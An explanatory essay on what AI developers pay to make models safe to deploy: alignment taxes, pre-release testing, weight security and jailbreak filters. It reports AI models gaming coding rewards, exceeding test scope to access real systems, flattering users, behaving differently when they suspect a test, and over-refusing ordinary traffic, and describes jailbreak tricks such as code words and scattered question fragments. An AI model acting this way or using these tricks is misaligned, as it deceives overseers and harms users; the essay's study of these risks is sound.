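# Developers' incentives to pay for making aligned AI safe and beneficial to deploy

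## What remains to be done once a model can be aligned

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train AI models, sell access to them, and decide how much to spend on making them safe. Some of that money goes to research on alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developer intends. Some goes to the work needed to turn research results into a model that people can safely use. If someone published a working alignment method tomorrow, people would still have to do this second kind of work before the public was any safer.

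Outsiders could at first do little to apply an alignment method to the models that most people use. Someone at each company would have to decide that the method was worth using. Engineers would have to fit it to the company's training process, run it on the company's models, and check that it had worked without making the models worse at what customers pay for. The company would still need defences against malicious users, a way to notice problems after release, and staff to fix them. It would have to repeat most of this work for each new model.

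Core alignment research is the search for methods that make AI systems aligned. Last-mile safety work is everything still needed, once a method exists, to make a particular model safe and beneficial in use. Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally for customers or internally by the developer's own staff and systems. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) defines alignment in nearly the same way, as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended, but it puts researching and applying alignment techniques in a single category. That category suits the paper's purpose of advising governments and foundations on what to support. It is less useful for working out who pays for each kind of work, because a university can look for a method but cannot install it in a company's model.

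An aligned model can also do harm, depending on whose intentions it follows. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible to its users, and then to avoid harm. A tester playing an anti-AI radical got a suggestion from the early version to assassinate leaders of the field, with names and reasons. Guest and colleagues remark that this version would in some sense have been more aligned than the finished one. It served the user's wishes rather than OpenAI's, and OpenAI never meant to release it in that state.

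The phrase "last mile" comes from telecommunications, where it means the final stretch of a network, such as the wire to a single house. Logistics borrowed it for the last leg of a delivery. Applied to AI, the phrase suggests that some work can be shared across many models, but each model also needs work of its own. Writers on AI safety seldom use the phrase and mostly refer to deployment, the alignment tax and safeguards. Safeguards are measures around or inside a model that prevent, detect or limit harm, such as filters, access rules and monitoring. The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the word "mitigations" instead, and includes filtering training data and removing specific knowledge after training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that provide for tests during training,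 before deployment and after it, and for a halt if the mitigations fall short.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra cost, lost performance or delay of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, used the term in an August 2019 talk, the earliest use listed in Wiktionary. He credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". With no tax, nobody would have a reason to run the unaligned version, but if the tax were so high that an aligned system could do nothing useful, nobody would run it.

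*Alignment tax*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes two ways Christiano saw of dealing with the tax. People can try to get it paid, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. Or they can try to reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are already easy to align or making other kinds easier to align. If one laboratory finds a way to reduce the tax and publishes it, the others can use it too. But even if the tax is small, each company must still be willing to pay it for each model.

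Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT.

A performance tax is a loss of ability. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions, scores fell on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Mixing some of the original training text back in recovered most of the loss. Leike proposed to measure such losses in computing power: if the aligned model needs T percent more of it, at the time of use, to match the unaligned model on a task, the tax on that task is T percent. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one carries a tax of 100 percent. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the computing power, which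 makes a tax of 30 percent. (Leike's post gives 40, apparently overlooking that the unaligned model would have needed one answer on those tasks too.)

A development tax is the effort and money spent aligning a model, including researchers' time, computing power and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike roughly guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on the model's size, so the percentage could fall as models grow, although he thought companies would in practice put larger teams on more expensive models.

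A time-to-deployment tax is the wait between a freshly trained model and one aligned enough to release. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. By the time Leike wrote his post, OpenAI could reuse much of its code and data, and needed about three months to get a pretty good result. These figures are for the chatbots of 2022, and Leike did not expect the wait to stay this short, because he thought the same techniques would eventually stop working on more capable models.

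The alignment tax can also be negative. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Few companies need persuading to align a model when doing so improves the product this much. *The case for a negative alignment tax* discusses whether aligned systems could perform better more generally. But Leike noted that the InstructGPT comparison left out content restrictions and other safety measures, which can reduce performance when a model refuses legitimate requests. For that reason, he counted the cautious restrictions on DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, as a performance tax.

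On Christiano's map, the alignment tax doesn't cover all last-mile safety work. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out in a comment on *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's post about the same talk, that the map applies the tax only to alignment. Making systems competent and coping with their effects on the world appear separately, and Shah expected the coping to take extra work, some of it not technical. A developer's total costs can therefore be larger than its alignment tax.

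### The deployment problem

*Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the problems that would remain after a technical solution to alignment, warns that the advantage of moving first could keep developers from implementing that solution properly. It cites Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who distinguishes two problems. The alignment problem is the technical problem of designing a powerful AI system that behaves as intended and does not form dangerous aims of its own. The deployment problem is the strategic and political problem of what a company should do when it may be about to build a powerful AI system. Hurrying may cause a catastrophe, but waiting may let someone less careful get there first. Even if the company's own system is powerful and safe, others may still be building dangerous ones. Karnofsky compares this to a race through a minefield in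 which a single mine can endanger all the racers.

Karnofsky's deployment problem is much wider than last-mile safety work. It also includes monitoring rival projects, deciding which findings to share and with whom, and using safe AI systems to guard against dangerous ones. The two overlap in the work a developer does on its own model. Karnofsky thinks that making a model safe enough to sell could take much less effort than making it robustly safe, and a different kind of effort. A company can train away the bad behaviour that its testers see, but doing so may teach the model to hide the rest. He also expects a series of alignment problems, for systems of different abilities, rather than a single day on which somebody solves alignment. Developers would take whatever measures they can for a specific system in a specific setting.

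### Why developers might spend too little

The worry about funding rests on a short argument.

1. A method does not apply itself. Someone has to build it into a particular model and check the result.
2. Applying it costs money, time or performance.
3. Only the developer can do much of the work, because the developer holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the computing power and the records of use.
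4. The developer receives only part of the benefit. Much of the rest goes to people who never bought anything from it.
5. So developers may spend less on this work than it is worth to everyone.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Even in 2022, developers aligning a chatbot had to collect prompts and example answers and train it on them. They then had people compare the results, trained a second model to predict those people's preferences, trained the chatbot against that model and tested it, debugging along the way. The second premise fails when the tax is negative, and in those cases companies can be expected to do the work without being asked.

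The third premise is true of some tasks and false of others. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for similar cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. Only someone with the company's logs could have run it. Outside testers see unreleased models only because companies volunteer access, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported. But *Don't just aim for frontier labs* lists dangers that arise only once an organisation has put a model to work, such as attacks that hijack an AI agent's goal. The post argues that every organisation has its own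 setting and that the big laboratories cannot reliably simulate them all. *The factory gate fallacy* also rejects the idea that people who know how to make AI safe should mostly work at the laboratories. A bank that installs an AI agent must decide which files the agent may open, but it cannot retrain the model, so the premise holds for much of the work, though not all of it.

As for the fourth premise, part of a measure's benefit may be enough to make a developer pay for it. Guest and colleagues observe that the same techniques often make a system both safer and more useful, and that developers already have strong reasons to pay for usefulness. A company that captures a tenth of a measure's value will still buy it if that tenth exceeds the price. Any shortfall therefore depends on how far the measure's value to the company (the private return) falls below its value to everyone (the social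 return). The measures most likely to be neglected are those that protect outsiders without improving the product.

*Reshaping the AI Industry*, an essay about changing the habits of AI researchers, applies this argument in a thought experiment. Someone finds a fix that robustly solves alignment but adds 10 percent to the computing power needed to train any model. The essay suggests that developers might ignore the fix, or that the leading companies might promise to use it as soon as they train something that feels threatening, and then misjudge when that point has come.

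An imaginary training run would cost $1 billion and last 100 days, but a fix adds 10 percent to the computing power it needs. The developer could rent more chips for an extra $100 million, which would be a development tax. It could keep the same chips and train for 110 days, which would delay the model. Or it could keep to the original budget and date, and put about 91 percent (1 ÷ 1.1) as much computing power into the model's abilities. The developer can choose whichever option hurts least, and it incurs the tax once per model. A performance tax would be harder to bear because it recurs with every use. Leike thought a 10 percent performance tax "might be prohibitive" in a market where customers can easily switch to another supplier.

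There is a good case that companies would use a working alignment method. A commenter on *Alignment is not all you need* argued that a company with such a method and the means to win the race has already done the hard parts, and that failing to apply the method would be just as deadly as never having had it. Whatever made the company look for a solution should also make it use one. The essay's author replied that a system could serve its creators well and still be bad for the world.

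The reader's argument is strong where a company's leaders believe that an unaligned model would destroy them along with everybody else. It barely applies to a company that picked up the method from a publication and never believed in the danger, or to harms too small to ruin the developer. Karnofsky also imagines that safety takes about 10 percent more effort, and he finds even that situation nerve-wracking because so many developers could build powerful systems and any of them might skip the extra work.

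### Alignment is still unsolved

Nobody has such a fix, though some researchers think most of the work is done. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, from early 2026, describes one who quit his safety job because he expected current strategies to be enough, and David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, who cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, rates most current language models as pretty well aligned. Leike, who now works at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models were not really superhuman yet.

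The record since then has been less comforting. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies doubt that their strongest models can ever be safe to release. A month earlier, the evaluation group METR had done a fairly light outside check, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,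 Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal report.

Work "after alignment" is therefore partly hypothetical, but developers already do such work, with imperfect methods, each time they train a model. A technique that succeeds on one model may not succeed on the next, and *What is it to solve the alignment problem* treats confidence that a technique will also work on more capable models as a separate part of any safety goal.

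Leike wrote that if someone finds a solution that works for systems of any ability, the search for it is a one-time expense, but if every generation of models needs fresh alignment work, the expense recurs. He gave a hypothetical example of the recurring expense in which AI systems do the research themselves. The work would cost 1 percent of what it takes to develop the new model, and relying on aligned AI researchers, which perform worse, would add a tax of 1,000 percent. The total would be 1 + 10 = 11 percent of the development cost, which is close to the figure in the thought experiment. It would stay near 11 percent only if the performance tax on the next generation is not much higher than on the current one. Otherwise the taxes compound from one generation to the next.

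## Preparing a model for release

After its main training, a language model can continue almost any text, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. The table lists, in order, the steps a developer takes to turn the model into a product, up to the decision to release it. In practice the steps overlap. Security staff guard the weights from the start, and developers train a model further if it does badly in tests.

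| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who does it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | The raw model, example answers, ratings of answers | A model that mostly follows its developer's rules | The developer's training staff | Money, sometimes performance |
| Changing the training data | Training text and exercises, a choice of subjects to remove or add | A model with less (or more) skill in those subjects | The developer's data and training staff | Performance |
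| Internal testing | Successive versions of the model, test questions, simulated jobs | Scores and a list of faults | The developer's testers and hired specialists | Money and delay |
| Outside testing | Access to unreleased versions, some with safeguards off | A separate report on the same risks | Government institutes, nonprofits, specialist firms | Delay |
| Protecting the weights | Security staff, access rules, isolated computers | Weights that are harder to steal | The developer's security team | Money, slower internal work |
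| System card | Results from all the tests | A public report on the model's risks and safeguards | The developer | Staff time |
| Release decision | The results and the company's own risk thresholds | A release, a restricted release or another round of work | The company's leaders | Delay or lost sales |

### Alignment training

Engineers start with existing methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post-mortem of a failed ChatGPT update, describes much the same sequence that developers used in 2022. The model is trained on example answers, then through reinforcement learning, which shifts it towards answers that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Choosing and weighting these signals is difficult, and OpenAI keeps experimenting with new ones. In the year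 after GPT-4o's launch in May 2024, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new training of this kind.

If an audit turns out badly, staff have to go back and change the training. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a loop for this. Staff audit the model at several points during training, and if they see signs of misalignment, they look for a rough cause in the training logs, the data or earlier saved versions. They then rewind the training as far as necessary, change something and try again. When Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found that the model was gaming its coding tasks to earn reward, and changes to the training partly fixed this.

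Each retry may waste much of an expensive training run, so developers have a financial reason to limit retries. They also have a safety reason, because retraining against the same tests can teach a model to hide its faults, as Karnofsky warned. According to a guess in Anthropic's essay, a developer with many excellent and varied tests could retrain and retest thousands of times without making the tests unreliable, while an unlucky developer with two or three tests could make them unreliable in a handful of rounds. Better tests therefore make retries safer, but they also cost money.

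### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Alignment training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can also try to make the model worse at carrying them out by removing the relevant material from its training data. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and whose weights it planned to publish within two weeks. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. Users with the weights can also remove safeguards, so Moonshot had to build in most of the protection before release.

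K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the extra training increased. According to Maier's summary of Moonshot's explanation in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the skill came partly from security material in general training data and partly from security exercises during reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

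It then measured the effect of the removal on an in-house hacking test. The model gets a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. To succeed, it must make the program run code of the attacker's choosing within three attempts, while the software's defences are switched on. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, and the released version solved 81 percent.

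Removing hacking skills from K3.1 Pro lowered its score by 9.5 percentage points, which doubled the share of hacking tasks it failed. Moonshot reports a score of 85.7 percent for V4.1-Flash, an open model from its rival DeepSeek, so the removal put K3.1 Pro behind a competitor it would otherwise have beaten. It also made the model less useful to defenders, who use the same skills to find holes in their own software. This is a performance tax in Leike's sense, though few ordinary customers pay for hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7 percent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4. Moonshot compared the model with and without the removal only on hacking, so the results don't show whether it also became worse at ordinary coding. The financial cost is also unknown, because Moonshot gave no information about its training data or computing power.

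The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 percent of the same tasks. The score rose by 47.7 points from that model to the new one and would have risen by 57.2 without the removal, so the removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase. The new model still solved more than twice as many of these tasks as Kimi K3. Moonshot's "cut" in hacking skills is relative to a version that the public never had, so someone who reads only about the cut might think the new model was less dangerous than the old one.

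Outside tests support this. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July, British and American government testers gave K3 an overall score of 32.2 percent for its ability to mount cyberattacks, against an average of 76.2 percent for leading US models. By December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach that level.

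Moonshot had promised only that its open weights would not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that the model would stay behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI's result is consistent with that promise. But under that promise, open models can still become about as good at hacking as the best closed ones a few months later. Moonshot deserves some credit for publishing the comparison, because without the 90.5 percent figure nobody outside the company could have seen how little the removal achieved.

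### How much testing a model gets

Testers want to know both what a model can do and what it tends to do. A model that can design a weapon is dangerous if a malicious person uses it, even if it follows instructions perfectly. A tendency to deceive users is a problem even in a model that has no dangerous knowledge.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) illustrates the range of tests a model may go through before release. Its chapter on dangerous capabilities doesn't start until page 71. Earlier chapters cover harmful requests, tricks for getting around refusals, and instructions that attackers hide in material the model reads. The card also reports tests of medical answers and invented facts, and of whether the model respects restrictions, deceives users about its code, or behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. About 28 more pages cover whether people can monitor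 the model's reasoning and whether the model can evade a monitor if it tries. AISI and the safety group Apollo Research, both outside OpenAI, ran some of the alignment tests.

Two months later, on November 17, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra together with its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Public documents show the timetable for part of the model's testing. The system card covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with tests tied to particular levels of danger, "High" and "Critical". The section on biological capabilities runs from page 7 to 22. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) picks out some tests that were new to him. For one of them, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis. Unpublished results are hard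 to obtain, but they can't have been in the model's training data. In another test, the outside firm Sequitur Research had the model carry out simulated laboratory work to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms.

SecureBio, an independent group that studies biological risks, did its own assessment. It ran five tests of biological knowledge, two of multi-step work and one of refusals, and its virologists questioned the model by hand. On a test of practical virology the model scored about 61 percent, against 21.6 percent for human experts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates:

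- October 26: SecureBio gets access to the model.
- October 30: it delivers preliminary findings.
- November 6: OpenAI supplies updated versions, close to the ones it means to launch.
- November 13: SecureBio delivers its final report.
- November 17: OpenAI releases the model.

SecureBio thus had 18 days from first access to final report, and only a week with the launch candidates. Competition can shorten such periods further. Still, SecureBio found a serious fault in the first four days. One test consists of requests for help evading the screening that companies use to keep people from ordering dangerous DNA. OpenAI had given SecureBio a version of the model without its biological classifiers, the separate filters that block such requests while a model is in use. This version refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, although earlier pre-release models had refused all of them under the same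 conditions. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every time.

Ordinary customers would probably not have noticed the fault, because every version with the full safeguards refused all along. But attackers sometimes get past filters, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. In either case, only the model's own refusals are left. SecureBio found the fault only because OpenAI gave it versions with some safeguards off.

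### What the tests cost

System cards mostly report scores and rarely give the cost of the work behind them, but one can roughly estimate it for a single exercise. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card for the two models, quotes the results of a trial in which biology experts worked on difficult problems with the help of Claude Mythos 5.2. The trial had two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare earths, with 16 participants each. Each participant had about 16 hours. If all 32 used the whole time, the trial took about 512 hours of expert work. At an assumed $150 an hour, the fees would come to about $77,000, not including the cost of designing the scenarios and grading the reports.

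Even a hundred such exercises would cost less than 1 percent as much as the $1 billion training run imagined earlier. Delay probably costs the company more. A finished model earns nothing from customers while it sits with testers for three weeks, and the company may have to retrain it if the testers find a problem.

More money would not solve every problem with testing. For example, a model may behave well because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for this in its audits of Mythos 5.2, using tools that read a model's internal states. In 43 percent of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. The post criticizes Anthropic for doing little to estimate how much, or in which direction, this awareness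 changes the model's behaviour. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, good scores are weaker evidence that it will behave well after release.

### Why old results don't carry over

Developers can't test once and reuse the results, though that would be much cheaper, because new training can undo what earlier training achieved. In the SecureBio episode, GPT-6 Astra refused every request to evade DNA screening, but an early version of a successor released about ten weeks later had almost stopped refusing such requests, though nobody had intended this change.

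Test results can go out of date even for a single model. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, but some of the model's hacking tests used an early internal version. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the early version was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version partners received was much stronger. People who looked only at the early results concluded that the model was nothing special.

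Updates to models already on sale also need checks. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page recently listed eight new system cards and additions to old ones, including an October update of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and another update of Luna dated October 29. A company can save some of the expense by reusing old tests on new models, but somebody has to read the results each time. And once a model gets nearly everything right on a test, that test can no longer show whether the model's successor is more dangerous.

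### Protecting the weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets the model without its filters and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. Developers therefore limit who can read the files, restrict what can leave the computers that hold them, and watch for intruders and disloyal staff. They also have to guard against the model itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security in an appendix on monitoring the company's own use of its models, among measures that block harmful actions, such as reviews of code changes and isolated environments for AI agents.

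Guards, network controls and access rules cost money, and researchers work more slowly if they need permission to use a model. Even the company would find it hard to calculate how much it spends on these measures for safety, because they also protect customers' data and trade secrets. An accountant would have to decide how much of each expense to charge to safety.

Companies have good reasons to pay for much of the security that protects a model's weights. The weights are the product, and a rival who copied them would avoid the cost of training. But developers also have to consider thieves who don't want to compete with them. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights and quietly used them for cyberattacks, the developer might lose few sales, and the victims would bear most of the harm. Defending against such a thief presumably costs much more than defending against a rival, so this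 is where companies are most likely to spend less than the public interest requires.

Moonshot published its model's weights, so it no longer has to worry about theft of the finished model or pay to guard the weights. However, it also can't withdraw the model or add protections later.

### The decision

A developer's own staff use a model before the public does, so the developer decides on internal use first. Anthropic's risk report describes a review before internal deployment, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 has a chapter on the subject. The developer then decides on release to customers. Test results matter to that decision because companies have tied safeguards to levels of danger. For example, OpenAI treated the three GPT-5.6 models as "High" risks in both cybersecurity and biology, and gave each one safeguards suited to its abilities before release.

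A company can also decide against a general release, even of a model it could sell. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because it was so much more capable than earlier models, and offered it only to a few partners for defending software. Anthropic gave up sales as a result, at least for a time.

This process is weak in that the company sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and judges the results. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its higher threshold for biological weapons, but he wanted to know what score would have crossed it. He called such marginal judgements "a function of vibes", though he granted that they mostly turn out well. He disagreed with another of Anthropic's judgements, that the model stayed below the threshold for automating AI research. METR had just estimated that AI was making research inside Anthropic go about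 1.9 times as fast.

A company can also release a model without giving outside testers access first. Anthropic reportedly did this to AISI with Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, describes this as a first for an Anthropic model. The system card for Mythos 5.2, published two months later, again has a section on AISI's tests.

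### The flattering GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Releasing the update was a mistake, and OpenAI later explained how it came to make it.

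The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI had plenty of tests:

- Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good.
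- Safety tests that could block a release. These mostly concerned malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide, and the tests for deception and invented facts served mainly to track progress.
- Conversations between the model and experienced staff. Some of them said it "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery.
- A trial with a small number of users, measured by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the update.

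OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company's written rules for its models discouraged it, staff had discussed the risk for a while, and researchers there were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company had people who could have tested for sycophancy, but nobody had yet done the last-mile work of making that research part of the checks before a release.

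OpenAI's leaders gave good test results more weight than the unease of a few testers. In hindsight, the user trial was weak evidence, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win thumbs-up ratings and then checked, among other things, whether it won them. A more flattering model would do well on such a test. User approval is also closely tied to a company's revenue, while damage to someone's mental health may take months to appear and may never show up in a rating.

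OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company corrected its mistake quickly once it was visible, but the correction was easy because the old version was ready and users could see the fault for themselves. Correction would probably be harder for a model that hides its misbehaviour, or for one whose weights are already public.

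Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to its testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes along with their known limitations. By September 2026, the system card for GPT-6 Astra included mental health tests in which simulated users pressured the model. The promise to block launches is harder to check from outside, because the public rarely hears about updates that a company decided not to release.

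## Keeping a released model safe and useful

Once a model is on sale, people use it in ways that nobody tried before release, and some of them want to do harm. The developer has to keep defending and repairing the model while it is in service. Much of this work grows with use. A filter, for example, has to check every request, while a test before release costs about the same whether a thousand people or a billion later use the model.

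An input filter checks what a user sends, and an output filter checks what the model writes. Both have to work almost instantly. Monitoring is slower. Staff and software search usage records for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as a dangerous task that someone has split into many harmless-looking questions. If they find abuse, the company can ban the account.

A banned user can open another account, so a company may also want to know who its customers are. Identity checks probably put off some honest customers, but they let a company relax its filters for people it has reason to trust. Anthropic does this for security professionals, who often need help with tasks that would look like an attack if anyone else asked. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these professionals can apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels of access since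 October.

When these defences fail, staff have to find out what went wrong, limit the damage and repair the fault. Sometimes they can restore an older version, as OpenAI did with the flattering GPT-4o. They can also withdraw the model. Quartz reported that in June 2026 Anthropic shut down two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, days after introducing them. It apologized to customers for the disruption and later restored access. A company that runs a model on its own computers can shut it down for everyone at once, but doing so also stops the income from the model, which gives companies a reason to avoid it.

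### How Anthropic trains its filters

Anthropic has published detailed figures for one kind of filter, Constitutional Classifiers. These filters defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The main concern is the universal jailbreak, a single trick that works on most questions in a dangerous field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains that an amateur trying to make a chemical weapon needs correct, detailed answers about many steps and can't tell good answers from bad ones, so a jailbreak that gets only one answer is of little use.

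Training a filter takes four steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content the filter should allow or block. In an example from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), recipes for mustard are fine and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers of both kinds.
3. Software translates and rewords these examples and disguises some of them as known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks.
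4. Engineers train another language model to tell the two kinds apart, using these examples and a stock of harmless requests.

The output filter checks the answer again after each new token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop an answer halfway through. If a new danger appears, staff can change the constitution and generate new examples.

### Paying people to break them

Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The programme paid out $95,000, a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size.

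However, the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a product that customers pay for. The attackers also exposed an installation error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a response. Even a good filter needs engineers to install it properly and someone to check their work.

For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, the researchers used a smaller model as the filter, added many more harmless examples and adjusted the blocking thresholds. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, this version cut the success rate from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It increased the computing power needed to answer requests by 23.7 percent and the share of requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was small enough to be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.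 But when Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the broader set of weapons, the filter wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. The drawbacks of a filter therefore depend partly on how many subjects it covers.

In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack the chemical-weapons filter for a week. It held for five days before four participants got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four $55,000. The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real criminal would have to try it out. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, whereas in normal service staff could investigate users who kept triggering the filter and update it once they understood how those users got past it.

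### Shrinking the bill

Work on the 2026 successor began with another search for weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two kinds of attack that got past the old filters. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and ask the model to put them together. An attacker could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemicals, so that a filter that checked only the answer would not flag it.

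The researchers therefore built a filter that reads the answer together with the question. Testers found serious holes in it less than half as often as in the old pair of filters, but it used 50 percent more computing power. To save money, the researchers put a cheaper filter in front, which passed about 10 percent of traffic on to the better one. The first filter can be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to a check by the second.

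Cunningham and colleagues then replaced the lighter filter with a probe, a small calculation on the internal states that the main model already produces. They estimate that a probe for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate model used as a filter. In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5 percent of it to the better filter. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block it.

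The table compares the four systems. A serious hole is an attack that got usable answers to more than five of the testers' questions.

| System | Computing power (old filters = 100) | Serious holes per million attempts | Refusals per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 100 | 18.7 | 73 |
| One filter for question and answer | 150 | 8.9 | 38 |
| Cheap filter first, better filter second | 27.8 | 8.8 | 36 |
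| Probe first, better filter second | 3.5 | 5.1 | 50 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1 percent extra computing power. That figure is for Claude Opus 4, while the old system's 23.7 percent was for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which presumably takes less computing power to run, so the same filter would add a larger percentage. For a fairer comparison, the table shows that the new system needs 3.5 percent as much computing power as the old one. Since 3.5 percent of 23.7 is about 0.8, most of the reduction appears to come from the new system rather than the change of model.

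Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on inference. A filter that adds 23.7 percent to that would cost $2.37 billion a year, and one that adds 1 percent would cost $100 million. The paper has 29 authors. If all of them had worked on nothing else for a year, at an assumed $1 million each, the research would have cost $29 million, a little over 1 percent of what the company would save in the first year by using the cheaper filter.

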